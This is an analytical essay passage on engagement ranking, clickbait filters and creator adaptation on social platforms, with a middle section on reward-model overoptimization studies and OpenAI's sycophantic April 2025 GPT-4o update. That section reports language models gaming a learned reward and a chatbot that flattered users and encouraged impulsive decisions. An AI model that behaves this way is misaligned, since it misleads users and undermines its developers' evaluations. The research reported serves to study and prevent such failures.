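That last example assumed that bad posts attract more engagement than good ones. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found this on their own platforms. It wasn't true everywhere, but they considered the negative relationship between quality and engagement large and important, and several had found it stronger for posts about politics or health.

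Most of the public evidence comes from Facebook. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were much more likely to count as low quality by the company's own score. A 2020 analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, got more "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" survey answers than average. Facebook also published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, and 60% to 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because they came from anonymous accounts or spam networks, or copied other people's work.

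Tom Cunningham, the workshop paper's first author, attributes this in his essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023) to engagement measuring immediate appeal. He compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would produce beautiful apples with little taste. Jokes and pictures suffer less because people can judge most of their value on sight, whereas they can't tell by looking whether a surprising claim about a vaccine is true.

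However, filtering can produce the same pattern even if engagement and quality are unrelated. Imagine a pool of 1,000 posts divided equally into four groups:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | 250, shown | 250, shown |
| Low engagement | 250, shown | 250, not shown |

In the whole pool, half the posts are good, whether their engagement is high or low. The platform shows a post if it is engaging or good, so nobody sees the posts that are neither. Among the posts people see, half of the engaging ones are good, compared with all of the less engaging ones. An analyst looking only at the feed would conclude that engagement goes with low quality, but the platform's rule created that pattern.

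Facebook's survey on reach may have this problem, because its filters had already influenced which posts people saw and rated. Comparisons with chronological feeds can mislead in the opposite direction. In a 2020 experiment, switching users to chronological order increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the usual ranking also included quality filters, so the increase doesn't show that engagement favours trustworthy sources. A platform can avoid both problems by rating a random sample of candidate posts before it ranks or filters them. The workshop participants thought there was often enough evidence to infer a real negative relationship, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

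The distinction matters when a platform sets its weights. *Ranking by engagement* gives a formula for predicting how much a post contributes to retention from its engagement and quality, assuming that all three follow a joint bell curve:

weight on engagement = (a − c × b) / (1 − c²)

weight on quality = (b − c × a) / (1 − c²)

Here a and b are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and c is their correlation with each other. If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and c is zero, the weights are 0.3 and 0.2. If c is −0.3, they rise to 0.40 and 0.32, with the larger increase for quality. Both rise because content that scores high on one signal tends to score low on the other, which hides part of each signal's benefit. But if c is zero in the pool and only appears to be −0.3 in the filtered feed, the platform will give quality too much weight.

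If bad clicks are more common on the most popular posts, a filter's flags are more reliable there. The two columns of the first table could describe a single platform where 2% of all clicks are bad and 20% of clicks on the posts with the highest reach are bad. If the classifier's error rates are the same for both, its precision would be 27% on all posts and 82% on the popular ones. This is a good reason to concentrate a filter on posts that are about to reach many people, although each false alarm there also affects more people.

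### Selecting too hard on a learned score

Researchers have measured how selecting by an imperfect score can go wrong with language models. One such score comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens as developers optimize more strongly for a reward model's scores. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it using 90% of those pairs. They then generated n answers to each question and picked the one that a smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the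 smaller model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the large model's scores for them rose at first and then fell.

Their formula for the gain in the large model's score is

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Here α sets how fast the gain rises at first and β how soon it turns down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the results are:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain |
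|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully tested it at 60,000.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus independent noise on a bell curve, a higher score would always mean a higher expected true score, as in the survey example, where 3 standard deviations became 0.6. The chosen answers' true scores would tend to fall short of the small model's scores, but stronger selection would never lower the expected true score. The researchers think the fall happens mainly because selection reaches unusual answers, for which the patterns the small model learned no longer hold. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too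 long.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Penalizing a chatbot during training for moving too far from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's and found that a formula from the earlier study still fitted well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

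In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more data can help. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K measures how far selection moves the answers from the original ones. Selecting harder therefore stops helping unless the amount of data grows too, and data helps slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 10%, leaving constants aside.

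The researchers tested this using a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of people, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the best gains very well. For the smallest model they trained, it explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A formula without the square root fitted almost as well, so it is less certain exactly how the gains grow than that they grow slowly. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

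This is discouraging for a platform that hopes to fix a weak survey model just by asking more people. In the theory, though, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a survey model can learn about one cookery video from answers about another. A better question or a new kind of evidence may also help more than additional answers to the old question.

### OpenAI's flattering update

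A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company also changed how it used memory and newer data, and that each change "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much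 on short-term feedback". Neither post shows that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

Changes that look safe separately can cause trouble together. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If another new signal gives the same scores as the user signal and has the same weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10, even though either signal could have passed a test on its own.

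When OpenAI tested the combined update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and its user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. A chatbot trained to earn approval should do well in such trials, just as a feed trained on survey answers should get better survey answers.

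### How far the comparison with feeds goes

The main conditions for these failures are present in both feeds and chatbots. Both select for high scores from a model that only approximates what people value. Choosing the best of n answers is also similar to picking a few dozen posts from thousands of candidates, as a feed does.

Feeds also have some protection because a feed's score is a sum of many predictions, so a faulty survey model with a small weight can do only limited damage. Platforms can also keep collecting new answers. Meta surveys viewers every day, so if its model starts to favour an unusual kind of video by mistake, people will soon be rating those videos. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated rounds of new feedback should reduce the damage from unusual cases, though not from ordinary noise. But new answers can't correct a survey question that measures the wrong thing, and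 more thumbs-up ratings from people who enjoy flattery can't correct a model that flatters them.

None of these experiments measured a feed, and in both Gao and colleagues' study and the 2026 one, another model supplied the "true" score. So they are good evidence that strong selection on a learned score can backfire, but they don't show when a feed's users would start to be worse off. Training also changes what a chatbot writes, whereas a ranker can only choose from existing posts, though the people who write them can learn what it ranks highly.

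## How creators and users adapt to a filter

A team trains and tests a filter on posts whose authors didn't know about it. Once the platform starts using the filter, authors can see which of their posts lose reach, and can then change whatever the filter detects, with or without improving them.

In the earlier example of a phrase filter, a headline with "you'll never believe" had an 85% chance of being clickbait. If nine in ten of the clickbait writers who used the phrase drop it, the phrase becomes only 5 times as common in clickbait as in other headlines, down from 50 times, and the chance falls to 36%. These writers might start putting the answer in the headline, which benefits readers, or they might switch to bait the filter misses, such as "Nobody expected who tripped on the red carpet." The filter flags fewer headlines in both cases, so the platform can't tell from the flags whether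 clickbait has declined or only been reworded.

### A game between creators

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models these incentives as a game in which the platform has no filter and ranks content by engagement.

1. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use "gaming tricks", such as sensational wording, that raise engagement but annoy users.
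2. A user arrives. From the posts this user would find at least as good as doing something else, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement score.
3. The user consumes the post. Its creator earns 1 for being shown, and every creator pays the cost of making their post.

In the paper's main example, the quantities are:

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + g × tricks

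user's utility = quality − tricks/t + a

Here g is the effort needed to produce one unit of tricks. It is always less than 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and a is the utility of a post made with no effort. The user's alternative has zero utility.

Suppose there are two creators, t is 1, and a is 0. Because tricks take less effort than quality, each creator uses as many as the user will tolerate, which is one unit for each unit of quality. If either creator always put in the same amount of effort, the other could win by putting in slightly more, so both vary their effort at random. At equilibrium, every level of effort between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The post with more effort behind it wins, and the winning effort averages 2/3. The table follows from the paper's formulas.

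| How the platform ranks | Cost of tricks (g) | Average quality seen | Average tricks seen | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| By quality alone | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper proves that posts with more tricks also have higher quality, because a creator who adds tricks has to add quality too or the user will go elsewhere. The proof assumes that tricks cost creators something and that all users have the same tolerance for tricks. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same group of users but not necessarily across all posts.

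A clickbait filter can remove the better articles when quality and tricks increase together. If one article has 0.2 units of each and another has 0.6 of each, hiding the second for its tricks removes the better article. The user would gain most if its author kept the quality and dropped the tricks, but under engagement ranking that author would lose to someone who kept the tricks.

The paper's second result is that raising the cost of tricks can lower quality, as the first three rows of the table show. Creators compete until their costs equal their expected winnings, so costlier tricks leave less to spend on quality. This result also assumes that users are alike. If they fall into many groups with very different tolerances, quality can be poor even when tricks are free, because each creator can hope to win only a small group and so invests little in quality.

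However, lower quality doesn't make users worse off in the table, because the tricks fall by the same amount. Users can even gain. If a is 1 instead of 0, raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14 but increases the user's utility from 0 to 0.08. The quality of a platform's posts can therefore be a misleading measure of the platform, and the fall in quality is only a weak argument against raising the cost of tricks.

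Engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. When a equals 1 and tricks take no effort, creators who compete for engagement add tricks until the user's utility falls to zero. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from effort, so they post something plain that is worth 1 to the user. This result requires that a post made without effort still be better than the user's alternative; otherwise, both systems give the user zero. The random system also chooses only among posts the user would want to consume, an advantage a real one would lack. With two kinds of users, Immorlica and colleagues find that engagement ranking does better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others.

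The model assumes that users can judge a post before consuming it, which is its most doubtful assumption for a study of bad clicks. A headline like "Council to ban cars from town centre" works because users can't judge the post before they click. For this kind of clickbait, the researchers reinterpret the user's choice as whether to leave the platform. The model therefore fits content that irritates people or keeps them watching too long better than it fits a single successful deception.

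### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the first result in a dataset from Milli and colleagues' research on Twitter, in which 1,730 people answered survey questions about tweets in their feeds. They measured tricks by readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The table shows the rank correlation between these two measures.

| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
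|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive, and all but the last are statistically significant. They are also weak, perhaps because people mean different things by "angry".

The bigger problem is that likes are a form of engagement. In the model, tricks raise engagement directly, so angry tweets would collect more likes even if their authors had put no extra work into them. A fairer test would measure quality without using likes, for example by having fact-checkers assess each tweet. The data fit both the theory and the simpler explanation that people like angry tweets they agree with.

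### From withheld answers to requests for comments

In April 2014, Facebook's *Cleaning Up News Feed Spam* (Owens and Turitzin, 2014) described "like-baiting", the practice of explicitly asking people to like, comment on or share a post so that more people will see it. In surveys, users rated these posts 15% less relevant on average than other posts with similar numbers of likes, comments and shares. This is good evidence that the requests had made likes a weaker sign of relevance.

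Facebook began demoting Pages that often asked people to interact with their posts. Its 2016 filter then targeted headlines that withheld the answer or exaggerated. In December 2017, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced a broader filter for posts that goad people into interacting, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook's teams had categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train it. The company said it would spare requests for help or advice, such as posts about a missing child or requests for travel tips. These can use the same words as engagement bait ("please share"), so the filter had to distinguish posts by their reason for asking.

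Facebook's filter covered only English at first, but by the end of June 2018 the company had added more than twenty other languages. In November 2018 it began demoting comments that contained engagement bait. Until January 2019, when it began demoting videos with engagement bait in their audio, creators could have avoided the filter by saying "comment YES" aloud instead of writing it.

The dates don't prove that each filter pushed creators on to the next trick. Requests for likes were already common enough to need a demotion two years before the headline filter. Facebook may also have started with written posts because they were easiest to process, and only later reached bait that had been in comments and videos all along. The sequence does show that filtering one kind of bait left Facebook with many others to deal with.

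### What platforms reported in 2025 and 2026

LinkedIn was still fighting posts that ask for comments in 2026. According to Social Media Today, it promised to filter out engagement bait over the following months, and gave "Comment 'Yes' if you agree" as an example. The Mainstream's *LinkedIn upgrades Feed with AI ranking and more stringent rules* reports that LinkedIn was also improving its detection of automated comments and "engagement pods", groups whose members agree to boost each other's posts.

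In May, LinkedIn targeted generic posts written with AI. The Next Web reports that in early tests LinkedIn's system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The author's direct connections can still see a flagged post, but LinkedIn stops recommending it more widely. The Decoder objected that LinkedIn had released no data anyone could verify, and that nobody outside the company knew how many legitimate posts the system flagged.

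LinkedIn also announced one of the patterns it would target, the formula "it's not X, it's Y". A person using a chatbot can avoid the formula by adding a few words to the prompt, and the post will be just as empty. The 94% figure comes from early tests, so it doesn't measure how well the system works once authors have made that change.

In July, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to posts. "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes," its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, told users, according to Fortune (2026). He said the reports would help LinkedIn adjust its models, and the company had blocked billions of attempts at automated activity in the previous couple of months. That figure shows the scale of the problem, but it doesn't include the attempts that succeeded.

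Meta concentrated on networks of accounts. Its *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) said that Facebook would show comments less if it detected coordinated fake engagement in them, and that it had removed more than 100 million fake Pages in 2024. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* pointed out that the announcement didn't mention AI-generated spam.

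In July 2025, Meta deleted fourteen of its published rules on which content it demotes, according to the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. The deleted rules covered low-quality comments, posts with signs of suspicious virality, and Pages that Meta predicted to be spam. The spam rule had included Pages that used fake engagement or asked their fans to share posts. Meta may have stopped these demotions or moved them under other rules, so the log isn't proof that bait became easier to spread.

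Meta reported that views of original Reels on Facebook, and the time people spent watching them, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. The company had been penalising accounts that repost other people's work. The result is encouraging, but without a comparison group, some of the increase could be due to growth in Reels generally. Reposted videos are also a different problem from requests for comments.

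*How to Fight Clickbait*, a ByteByteGo newsletter article, describes PLUM, YouTube's new system for finding candidate videos. PLUM gives each video a short code based on its content, and a language model then generates the codes of videos a user is likely to watch next. In March 2026, LinkedIn likewise replaced five retrieval systems with a language model that matches posts to members by meaning. A post that says only "comment DONE" has little meaning to match, so such systems should give bait less of an advantage.

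That argument is reasonable, but LinkedIn's new system still receives each post's engagement statistics and each member's recent engagements. Its engineers improved retrieval by about 15% by presenting popularity counts in a form the model could use. Bait that collects comments can therefore still benefit. ByteByteGo itself says that creators can write posts to match valuable topics. On YouTube Shorts, PLUM raised click-through by almost 5%, but this doesn't show that it reduced bait, because bait also raises click-through.

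### Reporting an opponent

Users also adapt. Some report posts to suppress an opponent, as in the 2019 Twitter study mentioned earlier.

Suppose 10,000 people see a post in favour of car-free Sundays and 5 of them report it. A drivers' group then asks its members to report the post, and 100 do. If the platform uses reports to label training data for a quality filter, the filter may learn that words like "car-free" predict low quality and demote similar posts that nobody has reported.

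The damage depends on how the platform uses the reports. X predicts how likely each user is to report each post, so a model that personalises well would mostly hide such posts from people who resemble the drivers. A platform that instead gave each post a single quality score would lower them in everyone's feed, including the cyclists'.

LinkedIn's button has a similar weakness even without a campaign. TechCentral.ie reports that a flagged post disappears at once from the user's own feed, so people have a reason to flag anything they would rather not see, such as a rival's promotion. LinkedIn could measure the problem by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts without telling them which were flagged.

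### Withholding clicks to steer the feed

Someone who knows that a feed learns from clicks may skip a post they would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this is worth the effort. Users have two sides, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but in Shirali's the reflective side decides whether to open each item and the impulsive side determines how long the user stays.

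Users first commit to a strategy for how often they will open each kind of item. The algorithm then recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement, given those strategies. In one of Shirali's examples, a person at work wants calm music but gets distracted by a favourite singer.

Suppose a listener always opens calm music and stays for 4 minutes, but stays for 10 minutes when she opens a certain singer's music. If she opens the singer's music every time, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will play nothing else. To get calm music instead, she has to open the singer's music less than 40% of the time, so that it averages less than 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes. Each time she refuses it, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

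A simplified example shows why this takes foresight. Suppose the singer's music is worth 1 to her, calm music is worth 3, and the algorithm switches to calm music after she refuses the singer five times in a row. Over n recommendations she gets 3 × (n − 5) by refusing and n by giving in, so refusing is better only if she looks at least eight recommendations ahead. Shirali proves that such a threshold exists in the full model, and that it can be high. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own.

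A "not now" button can make this much easier. Suppose she can listen to the singer and press the button, at a penalty of 0.2, and the algorithm switches after two presses. She then needs to look only three recommendations ahead. The button should carry a small penalty so that somebody who wants more of the singer has no reason to press it.

The model rests on two generous assumptions, that the algorithm can work out users' strategies and that the reflective side plans perfectly. Shirali cites earlier papers by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence that real users behave strategically. Those papers don't establish how common this is on any large platform.

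Strategic clicking changes what a platform can infer from a log. Suppose that 30 of 100 people want to read an article, but 10 of those 30 skip it to protect their feeds. The platform records a click rate of 20% and may show the article less to everyone. Showing it less doesn't harm the feeds of the 10 who skipped it, because they do want fewer such articles, but it harms other readers. But if Ben from the earlier example starts skipping posts on purpose, his log will no longer match Ana's, and his skips will be better evidence of his considered judgement than his clicks were.

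### How ranking selects what people post

Posts can change even if no creator sets out to fool a filter. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (November 2026) argued that engagement ranking is a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, teaches people what spreads, and gradually changes what is available to see.

Bait can come to dominate a platform even if no author changes style. In an invented example, half the posts are bait and half are honest at the start. Bait gets more views, so its authors post more, and the ratio of bait to honest posts grows by 20% a month. After a year there are almost nine bait posts for every honest one. A filter that removed bait's advantage in views would stop the shift, even if it caught only some of the bait.

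Learning can speed up the process. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, review evidence that users quickly learn which posts bring likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing content, including false content, can become a habit. These habits would also slow the recovery, because people may keep posting bait for a while after it stops bringing likes.

Clementson uses the argument to explain why experiments on viewers have produced mixed results. During the 2020 American election, for example, changes to people's Facebook and Instagram feeds altered what they saw without measurably changing several political attitudes. Such a test doesn't measure the effect on what creators make. If a platform changes the feed for 1% of viewers, creators still get 99% of their views under the old ranking and have almost no reason to change. The long-running comparisons of ranked and chronological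 feeds that Cunningham and colleagues describe also measured effects only on viewers.

The argument is plausible, and it fits the incentives in Immorlica and colleagues' game. But Clementson's article is a commentary, and the lack of a measurement isn't evidence of a large effect. The supply of posts also depends on elections, advertising rates and, recently, how cheaply AI can write them.

### Whether filters can keep up

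When creators and users adapt to a filter, platforms can respond mainly by retraining it, hiding the signals it uses, or relying on signals that are hard to fake.

How much of the time a filter works depends on how quickly creators find new tricks and how quickly the platform retrains it. Suppose creators need two weeks to find a new trick, and the platform then needs four weeks to label examples and update its filter. The filter works for two weeks out of every six. If the platform cuts its delay to one week, the filter works for two weeks out of every three, and each new trick earns its inventor less. But a platform that gets its new labels from users' reports may quickly retrain its filter to detect the wrong thing.

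Hiding the signals also slows creators' adaptation, although they can post two versions of a headline and see which one spreads. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their metrics instead, because working out a secret metric takes effort that creators could have put into quality. Their model only weakly supports this advice, because it assumes that each additional unit of tricks takes more effort, whereas working out a metric is mostly a one-time task whose results creators can share. Secrecy also prevents honest publishers from correcting mistakes they don't know about. Facebook phased in its stricter demotions of Pages over several weeks in 2017 to give publishers time to change.

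Signals that are hard to fake seem the most promising. If 200 organised supporters are among a post's 100,000 viewers, they can easily add 200 likes or comments. If the platform instead surveys 1,000 viewers at random, it will reach about two of the supporters. Immorlica and colleagues also suggest collecting such feedback as a rough way to rank by quality. Verifying identities is less useful here. LinkedIn says it has verified more than 100 million members, according to The Decoder. Verification makes fake accounts harder to create, but a verified member can still ask everyone to comment "Yes".

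A platform can't tell whether any of this works from a count of flags alone. Suppose a filter flagged 60 of 100 bait posts last year and flags 20 posts this year, all of them bait. Bait may have fallen by two-thirds, or there may still be 100 bait posts and the filter now misses 80. To find out, the platform could keep an unchanged copy of the filter, draw a random sample of new posts each month before ranking, and have people label them without seeing the filter's output. If the old copy gets worse on these samples while the retrained one doesn't, retraining is working. If the share of bait in the samples also falls, creators are making less of it.

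The second finding still wouldn't prove that the filter was responsible. To show that, the platform would have to apply the filter to some groups of creators before others, and to enough of their audience to affect what they earn. Facebook came close in 2018, when it extended its engagement-bait filter from one set of languages to the next. It could have checked whether bait in French declined after the filter arrived while bait in Polish, which the filter didn't cover until June, stayed the same. Silverman and Huang give the dates of each extension but no such comparison. *It's the Algorithm*, a large field study of measures against misinformation, says more generally that platforms routinely reduce the reach of posts but haven't published evidence of how well this works.

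## What happened when platforms turned filters on or off

Some of the evidence that platforms haven't published has come out in other ways. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. A consortium of news organisations obtained these copies, according to BNN Bloomberg. The reporter Jeff Horwitz told Hendrix (2023) that he had more than 20,000 unredacted pages to draw on for *Broken Code*, his book about the company. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from internal documents, company statements and books. Four of the tests they describe changed a quality filter or something close to one.

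| What the platform changed | Length of test | Reported result | Origin of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | At least two years | Impressions about 0.4% higher after one month, overall activity lower after two years | Internal document from 2019 for the first month, Horwitz's book for the later result |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | At least three months | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks, higher than in a holdout after three months | Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, quoted in a book by John Doerr |
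| Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content | 15 days in 2020 | 12% fewer views of misinformation | Internal document |
| Facebook used predicted dislikes in ranking | Not given | 8–10% less "viral inflammatory content", and three survey measures up by 3.3% to 4.3% | Internal document from 2022 |

Outsiders can't recalculate the results from these summaries. The tests are also several years old, and both companies have changed their ranking since.

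### Why a two-week test can mislead

Facebook's long test came closest to switching the filters off. It gave one group of users, the "minimal integrity holdout", fewer quality terms. Removing the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show adverts) had the biggest effect. Activity rose at first, as we'd expect, because a click on a misleading headline still counts as a click. After two years, though, these users were less active than people who had the filters.

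Facebook chose the group at random, so elections, holidays and redesigns should have affected both groups alike, which makes the filters the most likely explanation. But Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later drop, and "activity" could fall because people left or because they did less on each visit. If Facebook kept adding quality terms to the normal feed, the two-year comparison would cover more filters than the one-month comparison.

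Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and co-author of the workshop paper, accidentally reversed the two effects when speaking to Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. But his conclusion fits the paper's version. He said it is hard to convince people that something that hurts their metrics now will be good in two years.

An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose removing a filter adds 0.4% to impressions per visit but irritates people enough to reduce visits by 0.05% a month.

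| Time without the filter | Visits | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.025% | +0.37% |
| One month | −0.05% | +0.35% |
| Eight months | −0.40% | 0 |
| Two years | −1.19% | −0.80% |

At two weeks, the gain in impressions is about fifteen times the loss of visits. The loss would also be hard to detect. Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test of their survey model had a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points on sessions, slightly more than the loss in this example.

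A team testing whether to add the filter would see the same changes in reverse. Impressions would drop at once and visits would barely change, so the team would reject the filter if it launched only what raised engagement. YouTube's filter would probably have been rejected for the same reason, since watch time was still down after three weeks. Neither company has published its two-week figures, but the known results make it likely that both filters were lowering engagement at that point.

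Teams can overrule a metric, and YouTube evidently let its test continue, but losses of this size seem to have mattered at Facebook. In its advertisement for Horwitz's *Broken Code*, Penguin Random House describes the engagement lost by fixing the platform as "often measured in tenths of a percent" and as more than Facebook's leaders would accept. The 0.4% and 0.5% losses are in that range, though a publisher's advertisement is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

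The YouTube account is limited too, because Goodrow was describing his own company's success and there is no figure for the eventual gain. Watch time is also an imperfect measure of success. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, April 2019) reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics over the previous two years and was still working out what "quality" meant.

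In an essay on engagement ranking, Cunningham lists Facebook's demotions for engagement bait, ad farms, copied content, and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information, and reports that in most cases experiments confirmed a long-run gain in retention. This broader claim makes it seem less likely that the two-year result was a fluke. But some of the demotions may not have raised retention, and Cunningham doesn't give the individual results.

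A filter that passes its own test can also lose its effect later, either because other changes undo its work or because it breaks. Horwitz told Hendrix that Facebook didn't have working automatic checks for whether growth experiments increased hate speech until late 2019. Staff then discovered that six months of growth-related changes had been undoing their work on ranking. Between the days after the 2020 election and 20 January 2021, rule-breaking posts got about 8 billion views on Facebook because nobody had noticed that a filter for highly viral posts had stopped working. The failure was accidental and there was no control group, so the figure gives an idea of the filter's scale but not of how its absence affected users.

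### Shorter tests of predicted opinions

The "worth your time" result could mean that the model identified misinformation or that it simply pushed politics down the feed. The public summary doesn't include the total number of political posts, so we can't tell which. Suppose people see 1,000 political posts, including 50 that contain misinformation. If the new ranking shows them 880 political posts, including 44 that contain misinformation, views of misinformation fall by 12%, but its share of political posts is still 5%.

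It may not have identified misinformation. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and answers to most such questions follow engagement closely. The 2020 result could still be genuine, because he is describing a general tendency and the test covered one model and one subject. But asking people whether posts are worth their time may not remove false ones.

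The dislike model provides better evidence than Meta's 2026 survey model, which raised the same survey ratings it had learned to predict. The dislike model learned partly from people clicking the X in the corner of a post, but Facebook measured its effect by asking people questions about the posts they saw. Either the share of positive answers or the average score rose by 3.3% for "worth your time", 3.9% for "helps to understand political issues" and 4.3% for "leads to useful political discussions". These gains were small, however, and the summary includes nothing about retention.

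In an undated internal post, Facebook staff described a test, aimed at misinformation, of demoting posts that had travelled through long chains of reshares. They planned to check "core growth metrics" such as sessions, as well as inflammatory content and misinformation. One colleague asked whether the evidence came only from the United States. Another comment said that similar demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia had reduced inflammatory content, but the visible discussion includes no figures.

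### What chronological feeds reveal about filters

In 2020, Meta and outside academics replaced the usual ranking with a roughly chronological one for some users of Facebook and Instagram. Over three months, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of political posts in people's feeds rose by 15%, the share of political news by 40%, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70%.

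Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 2% of the posts in the usual Facebook feed, and a 70% increase raised their share to 3.4%. A user who saw 1,000 posts before the change would have seen 20 from those sources. If spending 20% less time on Facebook meant seeing 20% fewer posts, the same user would now see about 27 among 800. The number of posts seen from untrustworthy sources would have risen by 36%, about half the increase in their share.

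The experiment removed the engagement predictions and, if the test feed was like most others, some of the filters too, so neither figure measures the effect of the filters alone. To separate the two effects, we'd need to know what people see when a feed is ranked by engagement without the filters.

If that missing feed would have contained 5% untrustworthy content, engagement ranking was promoting such content and the filters were more than offsetting the effect. If it would have contained 2%, the filters were doing nothing and engagement ranking was keeping the share down. The 70% increase is consistent with both possibilities. Facebook's minimal integrity holdout was close to the missing feed, but public reports on it describe only how active its users were.

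Horwitz describes an "extremely hurried effort" at Facebook in the summer and autumn of 2020 to clean up the platform before the election. The usual feed may therefore have had more filters than in an ordinary year, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

An earlier Facebook test had a different effect on political content. In February 2018, a researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, and people hid 50% more posts, according to Social Media Today. Cunningham describes what seems to be the same test. After ten days, time spent was down 3% and still falling, engagement was down about 20%, and people saw 15% fewer political posts. This feed kept the rules against low-quality content and some rules for varying what people saw. Feeds called "chronological" can evidently differ a good deal.

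Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2022 paper found these users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users on the ranked feed, but that the share of "marginally abusive" tweets was 8% higher. Twitter's ranked feed also used quality measures, so this result has the same problem as Facebook's.

### Why satisfaction and well-being hardly moved

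Changes in ranking affect what people say about particular posts much more than what they say about their lives. In 2018, Facebook began favouring "meaningful social interactions", which raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change.

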